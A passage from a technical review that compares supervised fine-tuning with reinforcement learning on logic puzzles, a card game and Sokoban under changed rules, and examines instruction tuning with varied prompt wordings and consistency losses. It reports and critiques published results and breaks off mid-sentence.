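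LiMem treats all wrong answers alike, but it would also help to look at which wrong answers a model gives. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) proposes that a model relying on memory should keep giving the old answer after an edit that changes the meaning of a question. A Knights and Knaves puzzle with a changed clause or statement always has a new solution, so an experimenter could count how often the model repeats the old one. An eight-person puzzle has 255 possible wrong answers, so if the model often repeated the old solution, it would be hard to explain as a slip in reasoning.

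*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) measured memorisation separately from accuracy. It tested nine models on well-known riddles and on questions that look like them but have a plain, literal answer. The more strongly a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it (the odds were multiplied by 1.43 for each unit of memorisation) and the less likely it was to solve the matching question (multiplied by 0.76). Difficulty alone would not easily produce these opposite effects. The models had no special training on the riddles, but the result shows that a memorised answer can cause mistakes on a similar question.

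Xie and colleagues also tried to predict which puzzles a model had memorised. They labelled a solved training puzzle as "reasoning" if the model also solved its changed version and as "memorisation" if it didn't, then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart. Given one puzzle from each group, a classifier that used the text ranked them correctly 63% of the time for models trained on answers and 79% of the time for GPT-4o-mini trained with reasoning steps, compared with 50% for guessing. For Llama, using the model's hidden states raised the figure from 63% to 70%.

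Text length was among the clues that helped the classifier, which may have learned to recognise hard puzzles. Bao and colleagues found that models write longer solutions to problems that are hard for other models, so this clue fits the difficulty explanation at least as well as the memorisation one.

The labels also allow only two cases, in which a model either remembers an answer or reasons to it. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) instead treats memorisation as the extreme case of matching a problem to a familiar pattern, where the model has seen exactly the same problem before. A fine-tuned model could fall between memorisation and reasoning, with shortcuts that solve many new puzzles but not all. Xie and colleagues raise this possibility and leave it open.

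### Later training on the same puzzles

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with RL instead of worked answers. They used fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven people. The model wrote out its reasoning, and a program rewarded it for using the required format and for identifying everyone correctly. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved and includes OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting for comparison.

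| Number of people | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before RL | 49 | 40 | 25 | 11 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen after RL | 99 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 91 | 80 | 67 |
| o3-mini | 99 | 98 | 97 | 95 | 94 | 89 | 83 |

The fine-tuned model's accuracy fell by 13 points from seven-person puzzles to eight-person puzzles, which were not in the training data. This was close to the 11-point drop from six people to seven, and o3-mini's accuracy also fell over the same range. The fine-tuned model also improved on its starting scores in two mathematics competitions, by 125% on AIME and 38% on AMC.

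Scores from different studies of these puzzles are not always comparable. Xie, Gao and colleagues found that a version of o1 solved 20% of eight-person puzzles, whereas Xie, Huang and colleagues reported 86% for o1.

Xie, Gao and colleagues also compared RL with SFT, measuring LiMem on the training puzzles. For the SFT data, they sampled solutions from the original Qwen model and kept the shortest correct ones. SFT raised test accuracy slightly, while LiMem rose quickly. RL raised test accuracy much more, with little increase in LiMem and sometimes a decrease. They conclude that SFT leads the model to memorise, while RL leads it to generalise.

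This conclusion is too broad because it rests on only one kind of SFT. The original model solved only 2% of seven-person puzzles, so the SFT data probably contained few solutions to the hardest ones. The solutions were also short, while the RL model's responses grew from about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) to 2,000 and included checks of earlier steps. Once a model can solve over 90% of new five-person puzzles, it will also solve most changed ones, so its LiMem is bound to be fairly low.

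The length and style of the solutions can make a large difference to the results of SFT. In *Warm Up Before You Train*, Shrestha, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on long Knights and Knaves solutions from a stronger reasoning model, without removing the wrong ones. Its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 43.8% to 54.0%, and its score on a programming test from 32.5% to 47.8%. When they instead used short solutions to the same type of puzzle, from a model that did not reason at length, the fine-tuned model overfitted to the puzzles and its accuracy on MATH fell to 11%.

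SFT on other subjects can damage a model's ability to solve the puzzles. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, started with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that solved 31% of them. After SFT on mathematics it solved 15%, and after SFT on science 10%. RL on the same subjects left it at 33% and 31%, respectively. The model solved 9% after SFT on mathematics, science, logic and programming one after another, but 34% after SFT on all four mixed together, so the loss was avoidable without RL.

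RL still depends on the model already solving some puzzles. *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (2026) used SFT to train a one-billion-parameter Gemma model on 1,000 examples, then trained it on 5,000 harder puzzles. Two ordinary RL methods produced little or no improvement, but adding a search for better solutions to train on produced steady gains.

Combining SFT with RL can also help with puzzles larger than those used in training. *Beyond Two-Stage Training* (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on smaller puzzles and held out those with six to eight people. The original model solved 0.7% of the held-out puzzles, compared with 18.0% after RL alone and 30.0% after training with a method that coordinates SFT and RL. That method also solved 75.0% of the puzzles with two or three people, compared with 53.0% for RL alone, so its advantage was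 not specific to new sizes.

Some newer training puzzles already include one of the rewordings from the 2024 tests. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) uses the Reasoning Gym generator, which varies the role names, so some puzzles have heroes and villains instead of knights and knaves. A model trained on these puzzles sees different names for the truth-tellers and liars, but not puzzles in which knights lie.

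## Sokoban and a card game under changed rules

Models fine-tuned on Knights and Knaves puzzles solved almost none of the versions in which knights lied, even though the prompt stated the new rule. Other researchers have studied this kind of failure in a card game, a navigation task and the puzzle game Sokoban. One team attributed it to supervised fine-tuning (SFT) itself, while another attributed most of it to training prompts that always stated the same rule.

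### The case against SFT

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, used a card game called General Points. The player gets four cards and must combine their values to make 24, using each card exactly once. With an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king, one answer is 3 × 10 − 6 × 1 if the king counts as 10. If the king counts as 13, that answer is no longer valid, but (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3 is.

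In training, the prompt always gave jacks, queens and kings a value of 10. In the test, it gave them values of 11, 12 and 13, and every hand included at least one of these cards. In the navigation task, the model followed directions through city streets. It trained with compass commands such as "northeast" and had to use relative ones such as "slightly right" in the test.

Chu and colleagues first trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on each task with SFT, then continued with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of computation for both. The table gives the percentage accuracy under the changed rule. For navigation, accuracy is the share of individual steps that were correct.

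| Task | Starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, cards described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, cards shown in an image | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, streets described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, streets shown in images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

SFT lowered accuracy on every task, and RL raised it. The same thing happened when the team trained on images of black cards and tested on red ones. The paper's title is now a common summary of how the two methods differ.

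The results vary more across tasks than the title suggests. In the card game, RL added only about three points, and the RL model still failed 85% of the hands. The largest differences arose because the SFT model's performance collapsed in navigation.

Practice at correcting mistakes also explains part of RL's gain. During RL training, a checker flagged wrong formulas and the model could try again, up to five times per hand. The SFT examples contained only a single correct answer. In a separate comparison on the text version of the card game, RL improved accuracy under the new rule by 0.48 points with one round of checking and by 5.99 points with ten.

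Chu and colleagues considered whether the SFT data were at fault. They repeated the SFT with examples that included failed attempts and the checker's messages, and accuracy under the new rule still fell. They concluded that memorisation comes from "the fundamental nature of SFT training". But a king was still worth 10 in all the new examples, so the experiment didn't test whether training on varied rules would help.

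Without any SFT beforehand, every RL run failed because the base model wrote long, rambling responses that earned no useful reward. Too much SFT was also a problem. RL could not repair a version of the model that, before RL began, got fewer than 1% of steps right under the changed navigation rule.

The example prompt that Chu and colleagues published for the changed card rule is also contradictory. It gives the face cards values of 11, 12 and 13, but gives them a value of 10 in its description of the answer format. This may just be a mistake in the figure. But if the test prompts had the same flaw, a model that counted a king as 10 was following one of two conflicting instructions.

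### Renamed commands in Sokoban

Lin and colleagues repeated the card experiment with other models and added Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid. The player can't pull a box, so the model has to plan ahead to avoid getting one stuck in the wrong corner.

The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 3,981 Sokoban positions, each paired with the correct next move. All the positions came from six-by-six boards with one box, and the commands were always "up", "down", "left" and "right". For testing, the team renamed the commands in the prompt to the numbers 1 to 4, the letters A to D, or an arbitrary mixture in which "&" meant down and "M" meant right. A model solved a board if it got the box onto the target within 30 steps.

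For the card game, they used 10,000 of Chu and colleagues' training examples, in which face cards counted as 10. In some tests, they made all face cards worth 5 or 7. The training examples already involved adding and multiplying values from 1 to 10, so these tests changed the rule without introducing unfamiliar arithmetic. Chu and colleagues' test, in which face cards counted as 11 to 13, changed both the rule and the arithmetic.

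After SFT on answers alone, Qwen solved 98% of Sokoban boards with the original commands and 0% with each of the three new command sets. Llama solved 92% and 0%.

A score of zero could mean that the model had stopped planning properly, or that it had planned well but used the wrong names. Lin and colleagues therefore measured whether each response was valid, even if it was a bad move. In Sokoban, a response was valid if it used one of the commands listed in the prompt. In the card game, it had to give the face cards their new values and form a legal equation, even if the result wasn't 24.

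Validity was high early in training and then dropped quickly. The models could evidently follow the new rules at first but lost this ability as they trained on the task. Accuracy under the new rules also fell to near zero, usually after a brief rise.

### The fake environment

Low validity shows that a model is breaking the new rule, but not what it is doing instead. To find out, Lin and colleagues built "fake environments", in which the prompt states the new rule but the scorer still applies the old one. In the fake version of Sokoban, for example, the prompt tells the model to answer with the numbers 1 to 4, but the scorer accepts only "up", "down", "left" and "right".

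A model that follows the prompt will score 0% here, because the scorer rejects every number. A model confused by the unfamiliar prompt will also do badly, since one wrong push can make a board unsolvable. Only a model that plans correctly and keeps using the old commands can get a high score.

Qwen scored 93%, so it was solving nearly as many boards as before, but with commands that the prompt had replaced. It scored 0% under the renamed commands because it had stopped using the part of the prompt that defined them, not because it lacked skill at Sokoban.

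The same pattern appeared in two other cases. Llama scored 90% in the fake version of Sokoban, close to its 92% on ordinary boards. In the card game, it solved 71% of ordinary hands, 0% when face cards were worth 5 or 7, and 68% in the fake version.

In the card game, Qwen solved 61% of ordinary hands, about a quarter of those with face cards worth 5 or 7, and only 1% in the fake version. It was not simply applying the old rule, so the explanation that fits the other three cases doesn't fit this one.

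### Why a fixed rule drops out

Lin and colleagues call their explanation the frozen-prompt hypothesis. It follows fairly directly from the loss. Divide each prompt into a rule $r$ and a puzzle $s$, such as a board or a hand of cards. If every training prompt states the same rule $r_0$, SFT minimises the average of

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid r_0, s).$$

The loss involves only the rule $r_0$. A model that works out the answer from $s$ alone can get as low a loss as one that also uses $r_0$, and the two differ only when the rule changes. Training on each Sokoban example also makes one of the four old commands more probable, and no example makes them less probable when the prompt has renamed them. This is probably why the models lost an ability they started with, although the loss alone doesn't prove it.

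The same argument applies to RL. If the rule never changes, a model that ignores the stated rule can earn as much reward as one that follows it. RL on a fixed rule can preserve the ability to follow new rules, but it doesn't teach that ability. This would explain why RL could not repair Chu and colleagues' overtrained model, which had already lost the ability.

RL may do less damage because it reinforces answers that the model already gives, so the model changes less. Lin and colleagues tested this idea by adding a penalty to SFT that kept the model close to its starting point:

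$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \alpha \lVert \theta - \theta_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ for their values before fine-tuning, and $\alpha$ for the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha = 0.5$, Llama solved between 48% and 67% of Sokoban boards with renamed commands, up from 0%. However, the penalty preserved the model's ability to follow rules partly by preventing it from learning the task. Its accuracy with the original Sokoban commands fell from 92% to 77%, and its accuracy under the card game's original rule fell from 71% to 15%.

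They also tried penalising changes in the model's output probabilities. Two rows of those Sokoban results are identical for Qwen and Llama in every column, which looks like a copying error, so it's hard to conclude much from them.

### Varied rules and written reasoning

If a fixed rule causes the problem, varying it in training should help. For each Sokoban example, Lin and colleagues picked four random words to replace the commands and stated in the prompt what each one meant. The model could no longer get a low loss without using that statement. In the card game, they gave the face cards several different sets of values, such as 8 for all three, or 7 for jacks, 8 for queens and 9 for kings. (This is not the same as paraphrasing an instruction.)

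They also tried chain-of-thought supervision, varied rules combined with reasoning, and RL. The table shows Qwen's accuracy in percent. "Mixed symbols" is the version of Sokoban with arbitrary command names, and "hardest boards" are ten-by-ten boards with two boxes and the original commands.

| Training | Sokoban, original commands | Sokoban, mixed symbols | Sokoban, hardest boards | Cards, original rule | Cards, face cards worth 5 | Cards, face cards worth 12 | Five cards |
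|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98 | 0 | 19 | 61 | 23 | 7 | 0 |
| Answers, varied rules | 91 | 84 | 9 | 78 | 71 | 9 | 1 |
| Reasoning | 100 | 22 | 28 | 95 | 90 | 85 | 26 |
| Reasoning, varied rules | 100 | 100 | 40 | 96 | 93 | 90 | 29 |
| RL | 90 | 55 | 10 | 93 | 80 | 82 | 22 |

Training with varied rules raised Qwen's accuracy on the mixed symbols from 0% to 84% and Llama's from 0% to 85%, even though the symbols were not among the random words used in training. Both models' scores in the fake environments dropped to 0%, as they should if the models had started following the prompt. Qwen did slightly worse with the original commands.

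Reasoning alone helped less reliably with the renamed commands. Qwen solved 80% of boards when the commands were numbers and 73% when they were letters, but only 22% when they were mixed symbols. Llama solved between 21% and 43% with the renamed commands, and it still solved 32% of boards in the fake environment. It had evidently learned to reason about the board but often answered in the old commands.

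In the card game, by contrast, reasoning alone was almost enough. When face cards were worth 5, it raised Qwen's accuracy to 90% and Llama's to 91%. The games may have differed because a written solution to a hand normally has to include the value of each card, which makes the rule harder to skip, while in Sokoban a model can reason about directions throughout and need the new names only for the last word. The team didn't test this explanation.

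### Larger numbers and harder puzzles

Training on varied rules helped little on tasks that needed more skill. When face cards were worth 12, models trained on varied rules with answers but no written reasoning solved only 9% (Qwen) and 10% (Llama) of hands. The same models solved between 64% and 72% when face cards were worth 5 or 7, so they could read and apply a new rule, but they lacked practice with numbers above 10. Adding written reasoning to the training examples raised both scores to 90%.

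Lin and colleagues' models had learned to follow new rules after training on varied rules and answers, but they scored only 7% and 6% on Chu and colleagues' original test, where face cards are worth 11, 12 and 13. A low score on that test is therefore poor evidence that a model ignored the rule.

Results were similar on harder Sokoban boards. Varied rules lowered Qwen's accuracy on the hardest boards from 19% to 9% and raised Llama's from 8% to 12%. Reasoning raised both models' accuracy, and combining it with varied rules raised it further, but the best score was only 40%.

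No method did well with five cards. The extra card greatly increases the number of possible formulas. Llama after RL had the best result, 37%, compared with 23% for Llama with reasoning and varied rules. This was the only test in either game on which RL beat that combination.

Some of the failures in these games therefore came from a missing skill, and others from a skill tied to the familiar rule.

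### How strong is the evidence?

The fake environments are the best part of the study because they test a prediction that could easily have failed. The high scores are very hard to explain unless the models were applying the old rule. The evidence that SFT is as good as RL is weaker.

Lin and colleagues tested only two base models on two tasks, both with short, exact rules and answers that a program can check. A model that learns to look up the meaning of four command words may not learn to follow a vaguer instruction, such as "be brief" or "avoid giving medical advice".

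For each model, the researchers also reported the checkpoint, or saved version, with the highest average score on nearly all the tests, including those with changed rules. A developer wouldn't normally have those scores when deciding to stop training. Because accuracy under a changed rule can rise and collapse within one training run, this choice probably makes all the methods look somewhat better than they would in practice. It can't explain the zeros after answer-only SFT, however, since choosing the best checkpoint should only have raised those scores.

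The written reasoning came from a larger Qwen model that the team had first trained with RL on each game. The method therefore still depended on RL, even though the models trained on this reasoning did not need it themselves. SFT on reasoning from people, or from a model without RL training, might have worked less well.

The comparison with RL is also uneven. The best SFT method used varied rules, but the team reported no RL run with varied rules. When SFT and RL both used fixed rules, neither was clearly better for Qwen in Sokoban. Reasoning-based SFT scored 80% with numbered commands, compared with 69% for RL, but RL did much better with mixed symbols. Llama's RL run solved only 43% of boards even with the original commands, so its low scores with renamed commands are weak evidence about RL in general.

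*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) criticizes the dispute more broadly. The experiments behind the dispute used very different conditions, and Chu and colleagues did not train on long written reasoning. Many comparisons also measure whether fine-tuning damages abilities a model already has, not whether it produces new ones. In Sokoban, following renamed commands is an ability the model already has and training can destroy, while solving a board with two boxes is closer to a new one. A method could preserve the first ability well but teach the second poorly.

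### Different solutions to the same puzzle

The solutions in training data can also vary in how they solve a puzzle. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, tested whether this variation matters when the number of examples stays the same. They collected a large pool of correct Sokoban solutions written by language models. A program summarised the steps of each solution and their order as a list of numbers, which they call a fingerprint. They then chose two sets of 86,792 solutions, one with widely spread fingerprints and one with similar ones.

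They fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter OLMo3 model on each set, then trained both versions with the same RL. They tested each version on 500 new boards, with 64 attempts per board. The version first fine-tuned on varied solutions solved 53.6% of the boards at least once, compared with 31.4% for the other. The rules of the game never changed, so this is evidence about new boards, not renamed commands.

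Their explanation depends on how this kind of RL learns. The model makes a group of attempts at each question, and training favours the ones that score above the group's average. If all the attempts succeed or all of them fail, there is nothing to favour. With $G$ independent attempts and a probability $p$ of success on each, the chance of getting a mixture is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

With eight attempts, this is about 99% when the model is right half the time, 57% when it is right 10% of the time, and 8% when it is right 1% of the time. A model that knows several ways to solve a puzzle may occasionally succeed on questions it would otherwise always fail, and RL can then reinforce those successes.

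The direct evidence for this explanation is thin. In a sample of only 64 mathematics questions, the model trained on varied solutions had mixed results on 35 (54.7%) before RL, compared with 30 (46.9%) for the other model.

The comparison also exaggerates the practical benefit, because nobody would normally choose similar solutions on purpose. The team tested their method on three public collections of solutions against random selection and several other ways of choosing examples. The method improved average scores by 1.2% to 10.8% in relative terms. Each result comes from a single training run, but the advantage is unlikely to be just luck because it appeared in many separate experiments, including one in which a single model wrote all the candidate solutions.

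RL may seem better than SFT partly because it learns mostly from questions the model gets right on some attempts and wrong on others. Questions that are far too easy or far too hard contribute almost nothing, so RL in effect selects questions of medium difficulty. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) makes this argument about models that handle both images and text, and proposes filtering the SFT data to close the gap.

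### Giving SFT as much data as RL

RL normally learns from several attempts at each question, while SFT often learns from one solution. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, compared the two methods after removing this difference. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 varied mathematics problems and tested it on twelve sets of questions on other subjects, including science, planning and booking flights. These tests measure whether training on one subject helps with others, but not how the model handles reworded questions or changed rules.

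RL made eight attempts at each problem. The team built SFT datasets that matched RL in four ways:

- **Problems:** one correct solution to each problem for which they could obtain one, for a total of about 15,000.
- **Solvable problems:** one correct solution to each problem that the model had solved at least once during RL, about 10,000 in total.
- **Correct attempts:** as many correct solutions to each problem as RL had produced, 39,623 in total.
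- **All attempts:** the same 39,623 correct solutions plus 98,641 wrong ones.

They made each dataset twice, once with solutions from the larger model Qwen3-14B and once with solutions from their RL-trained model. They also mixed the two sources. The table gives average scores on the twelve collections.

| Training | Solutions in the SFT data | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.8 |
| RL | – | 43.8 |
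| SFT, matched by problem, from Qwen3-14B | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| SFT, matched by problem, from the RL-trained model | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT, all attempts, from Qwen3-14B | 138,264 | 36.7 |
| SFT, all attempts, from the RL-trained model | 138,264 | 43.7 |
| SFT, all attempts, 90% from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B | about 138,000 | 44.4 |

With one solution per problem, SFT looked much worse than RL. Dropping the problems that RL had never solved improved the average, even though it left less data. Matching the number of correct attempts brought SFT close to RL, and adding the wrong attempts removed the remaining gap.

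The wrong attempts helped, which is surprising because they made up 71% of the largest dataset. Hou and colleagues suggest that many of these attempts contain correct steps before the mistake. Something similar may explain why Llama improved on Knights and Knaves puzzles after training only on wrong answers.

Extra solutions were more useful than extra passes through the same ones, much as varied biographies were more useful than repeated ones. In a further test, the team used fewer different solutions and repeated them to keep the total amount of training about the same. The average fell, so the improvement didn't come just from training for longer.

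The results suggest that SFT on well-chosen data can generalise about as well as RL. Hou and colleagues conclude that it can generalise better, but the best SFT model led by 0.6 points, and each of the two averages has a standard error of about 0.4. These errors cover only the choice of test questions, and another training run might have reversed the order. With a second base model, Qwen3-8B, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5.

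The source of the solutions mattered as much as their number. SFT on all attempts from Qwen3-14B still scored seven points below RL. It matched RL only when it used solutions from the RL-trained model, so this recipe, like Lin and colleagues', requires running RL first. Solutions from a model closely related to the learner may be easier to learn from because they require smaller changes to the learner.

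The average also depends heavily on two multiple-choice exams, which account for about 70% of RL's lead over the model trained with SFT on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question, so guessing should score around 10%, but the SFT model scored 1.1%. It scored 0.8% on a related exam, MMLU-Pro+. Scores this far below guessing suggest that the model often failed to give its answer in the expected form. RL scored 45.7% and 31.8% on these exams, but its lead on the other ten collections was only about 3 points. Some of what looks like a failure to transfer reasoning may therefore be a failure to follow the answer format, which is closer to what the fake environments revealed in Sokoban.

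### Rare solution methods

Hou and colleagues think that larger datasets help because they contain more of the rare ways to solve a problem. They had a language model label the methods used in each solution, and it identified 138, such as modular arithmetic and proof by contradiction. A few were very common and many were rare. More of the rare methods appeared a useful number of times in a dataset with eight solutions per problem than in a dataset with one.

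They tested the idea by training a model on solutions that used only the common methods. On MMLU-Pro, it used rare methods 455 times, compared with 550 for a model trained on the full range. Among correct answers, the difference was proportionally larger, at 40 compared with 108. Removing rare methods from the training data made the model less likely to use them, and less likely to be right when it did. But these counts don't show how much rare methods contributed to the overall score. A model that more often failed to give a usable answer would also have had fewer correct uses of any method.

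The team also proved a theorem about a very small network with one attention layer, the component that determines which parts of the input affect the output. In their simplified setting, each question has $K$ correct answers, which stand for different methods, and contains a separate clue for each answer. The SFT data nearly always use the same method, while RL rewards every correct answer equally.

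After training, both networks answer ordinary questions well. The test then removes all the clues except one, so only one of the $K$ methods works. The RL network still succeeds almost every time, and its error shrinks in proportion to $1/K^3$. The SFT network does equally well if the required method appeared in at least $1/\log K$ of the training answers to that question. If the method appeared in at most $1/K$ of them, the SFT network has at most a 50% chance of being right. With 100 methods, these thresholds would be about 22% and 1%, although the theorem strictly applies only when $K$ is very large.

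This supports the idea that SFT fails on methods that are rare in its training data. It doesn't show that enough data would let SFT match RL on every method, because the shares have to add up to 100%, so at most four methods could each make up 22% of the answers. The theorem also favours RL by assuming that training can calculate the expected reward exactly, so the network never has to find a rare method by trial and error, as a real model would.

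## Instruction tuning with one wording or many

Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on many tasks at once, with an instruction in every prompt that describes the task. It is meant to let a model carry out a new task from the instruction alone. The examples usually come from existing datasets, and a template turns each record into a prompt. One record in COPA, a dataset about causes and effects, asks why someone's view of a movie screen was blocked. The options are that the couple behind was whispering or that a tall person was sitting in front. Three of the templates that Sadrieh lists for COPA would present it roughly as follows, each time followed by the two options:

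- My view of the movie screen was blocked. Select the most plausible cause.
- Exercise: choose the most plausible alternative. My view of the movie screen was blocked because...
- My view of the movie screen was blocked. I am hesitating between two options. Help me choose the more likely cause.

Single-template training uses one of these wordings for every COPA record, and multi-template training uses several. The task and each record's correct answer stay the same in every wording, whereas the Sokoban and card-game experiments varied the rules.

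### Early evidence

Question-answering systems had trouble with paraphrases before instruction tuning became common. Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, summarises two early studies. In 2019, Gan and Ng paraphrased questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and the best systems of the time did significantly worse on the new versions. In 2021, Alting von Geusau and Bloem also found consistent drops in performance on paraphrased questions.

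In *ALERT*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned Meta's OPT models on ten reasoning datasets and tested them with five prompt templates. Models trained on answers alone did worse than the original models when an answer had to match the reference exactly, but better when the scorer ignored details such as punctuation and extra spaces. Fine-tuning had therefore improved the content of the answers but not their form. It also made scores vary more between templates, though less so when the training data included written explanations. The team concluded that the models had overfitted to the prompt format. But the templates differed in more than wording, since four of them contained solved examples with explanations, a format the answer-only models had not been trained on.

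Training on paraphrases can reduce this dependence on format. For *Unnatural Instructions*, Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022) started with 15 examples from the Super-Natural Instructions collection and had a language model write tens of thousands more in the same rigid layout. The model then rephrased each instruction, usually in two shorter and less formal ways. The table shows how an 11-billion-parameter T5 model scored after training with and without the paraphrases.

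| Test | Without paraphrases | With paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Super-Natural Instructions | 51.9 | 49.3 |
| T0 held-out tasks | 45.7 | 49.0 |
| BIG-bench Hard, original format | 16.0 | 28.1 |
| BIG-bench Hard, rewritten as questions with instructions | 29.5 | 29.4 |
| LMentry | 42.0 | 50.7 |

The paraphrases lowered the score by 2.6 points on the layout the model was trained on and raised it on most of the others. The two BIG-bench rows contain the same tasks, and the paraphrases helped only with the original format, so they probably taught the model to handle unfamiliar prompts rather than to do the tasks better. The training set with paraphrases was nearly four times as large, but the paraphrases still helped on LMentry when the team kept the number of examples constant.

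Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, tested models that had already trained on large collections of instructions. They had 36 graduate students write new instructions for two benchmarks and compared these with instructions from the models' training data. Across five models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, the new instructions lowered average accuracy by 2.2 to 5.6 points. (The introduction mentions a drop of 6.9 points for the largest Flan-T5 model, but the full results give 2.2.)

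The drop varied widely by task. It was at most 2.2 points on MMLU, a set of exam questions, but 14 to 16 points when Alpaca models had to sort text into several categories. The choice of new instruction also mattered a lot. On one group of questions, the largest Flan-T5's scores had a standard deviation of 1.8 points across familiar instructions and 8.5 across new ones. In another test, this model did better on average with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a new one for the right task, though the wrong instruction did specify the right form of answer.

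Unfamiliar wording may not explain the whole drop. In the benchmark with the larger drops, the students wrote instructions for specific tasks, whereas the familiar instructions were general, such as a request to pick a category. The students' instructions for MMLU were also general, and the drop there was small.

### Hundreds of wordings for one task

Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *PAFT*, used far more wordings. They had ten language models write prompts for each task, then used 400 prompts for training and 50 for testing. Every few training steps, they picked another prompt at random. They trained Llama 3 8B with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy across the 50 test prompts.

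| Task | One prompt, written by a person | One prompt, chosen by a search method | 400 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 92.4 ± 2.8 | 92.5 ± 2.4 | 93.8 ± 1.1 |
| PIQA | 77.9 ± 2.4 | 83.5 ± 2.2 | 89.1 ± 0.5 |
| WinoGrande | 78.2 ± 8.0 | 74.8 ± 3.8 | 82.0 ± 1.2 |
| RACE, middle school | 79.9 ± 6.3 | 83.5 ± 5.1 | 87.3 ± 2.2 |
| RACE, high school | 81.1 ± 4.5 | 82.4 ± 4.5 | 85.2 ± 1.7 |

The last column uses the team's default schedule, which changes the prompt every four steps. Their main results use the best schedule for each task, but this makes little difference.

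Training on many prompts raised average accuracy on every task and made the choice of prompt matter much less. However, the test may be a little easy, because the same ten models wrote all the prompts and the team split those prompts at random into training and test sets. The test prompts are therefore probably more like the training prompts than a real user's would be.

### Similar averages, different answers

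The standard deviations in the PAFT table measure how much accuracy on the whole test set varies between prompts. They don't show whether the model answers a particular question the same way with each prompt. Suppose a model answers ten questions in two wordings. It gets four right in both, three only in wording A, two only in wording B, and one in neither. Its accuracy is 70% with wording A and 60% with wording B, a difference of 10 percentage points, but half of the questions change between right and wrong.

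Sadrieh's master's thesis measures this effect. The global span is the difference in average score between the best and worst wordings, here 0.1. The local span is the difference between the best and worst scores on each example, averaged over the examples, here 0.5. The share of the local span that a fixed ranking of wordings cannot explain is

$$1 - \frac{\text{global span}}{\text{local span}} = 1 - \frac{0.1}{0.5} = 80\%.$$

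Sadrieh calculated this share for four models (Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 0.6B and Qwen3 8B) on eleven test datasets. On average, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the combination of wording and example. The average was about 75% on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It was 15% on HellaSwag, because a few wordings did badly on nearly all the examples.

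A high share can arise even if the model has no systematic problem with particular combinations. A model that chose between two answers at random would have a share close to 100%, because its errors would nearly cancel out in each wording's average but not on individual examples. Sadrieh's models always gave the same output for the same prompt, but a small change in wording can change a borderline answer much as chance would. This fits Bao and colleagues' finding that models are less consistent on harder problems.

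The training loss suggests why varied wording need not fix this. If $w_1(x), \dots, w_K(x)$ are $K$ wordings of example $x$, multi-template training minimises the average of

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid w_k(x)).$$

Each term in the training loss rewards the right answer to one wording of a question, and no term compares answers across wordings. A model that always answered correctly would also be consistent, but a model that is right 80% of the time can get the same loss whether it gets the same examples wrong in every wording or different ones in each.

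### Rewarding agreement

A consistency loss adds the missing comparison by penalising the model when its output probabilities differ between wordings. Sun and colleagues measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the model's probabilities for each possible next token $v$ under two instructions. If the model gives "yes" and "no" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 under one instruction and 0.5 each under the other, the divergence is about 0.37. It is zero when the probabilities match, even if both favour the wrong answer, so the ordinary loss is still necessary.

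The team had GPT-4 paraphrase the instructions, froze the models and trained only extra vectors placed before each prompt. For Alpaca 7B on the BIG-bench tasks, accuracy with new instructions rose from 42.9% to 46.6%, and the gap between familiar and new instructions shrank from 4.7 points to 1.3. For Flan-T5 3B, the gap shrank from 4.2 points to 2.2. Training the same vectors on the paraphrases without the penalty had almost no effect. Fine-tuning all the parameters on the paraphrases lowered both models' average scores, with or without the penalty.

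Choi took a more direct approach and taught models to check their answers against a paraphrase of the question. Each training example contains a question and its paraphrase. The model has to restate the question, write a paraphrase and confirm that it would choose the same option for both.

The test questions come from RoParQ, Choi's collection of multiple-choice questions in three versions: the original and paraphrases by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To select them, Choi gave Llama 3.1 8B each version with the options in eight different orders. A version passed if Llama got it right in all eight orders, and Choi kept questions for which one or two of the three versions passed. The measure of consistency is

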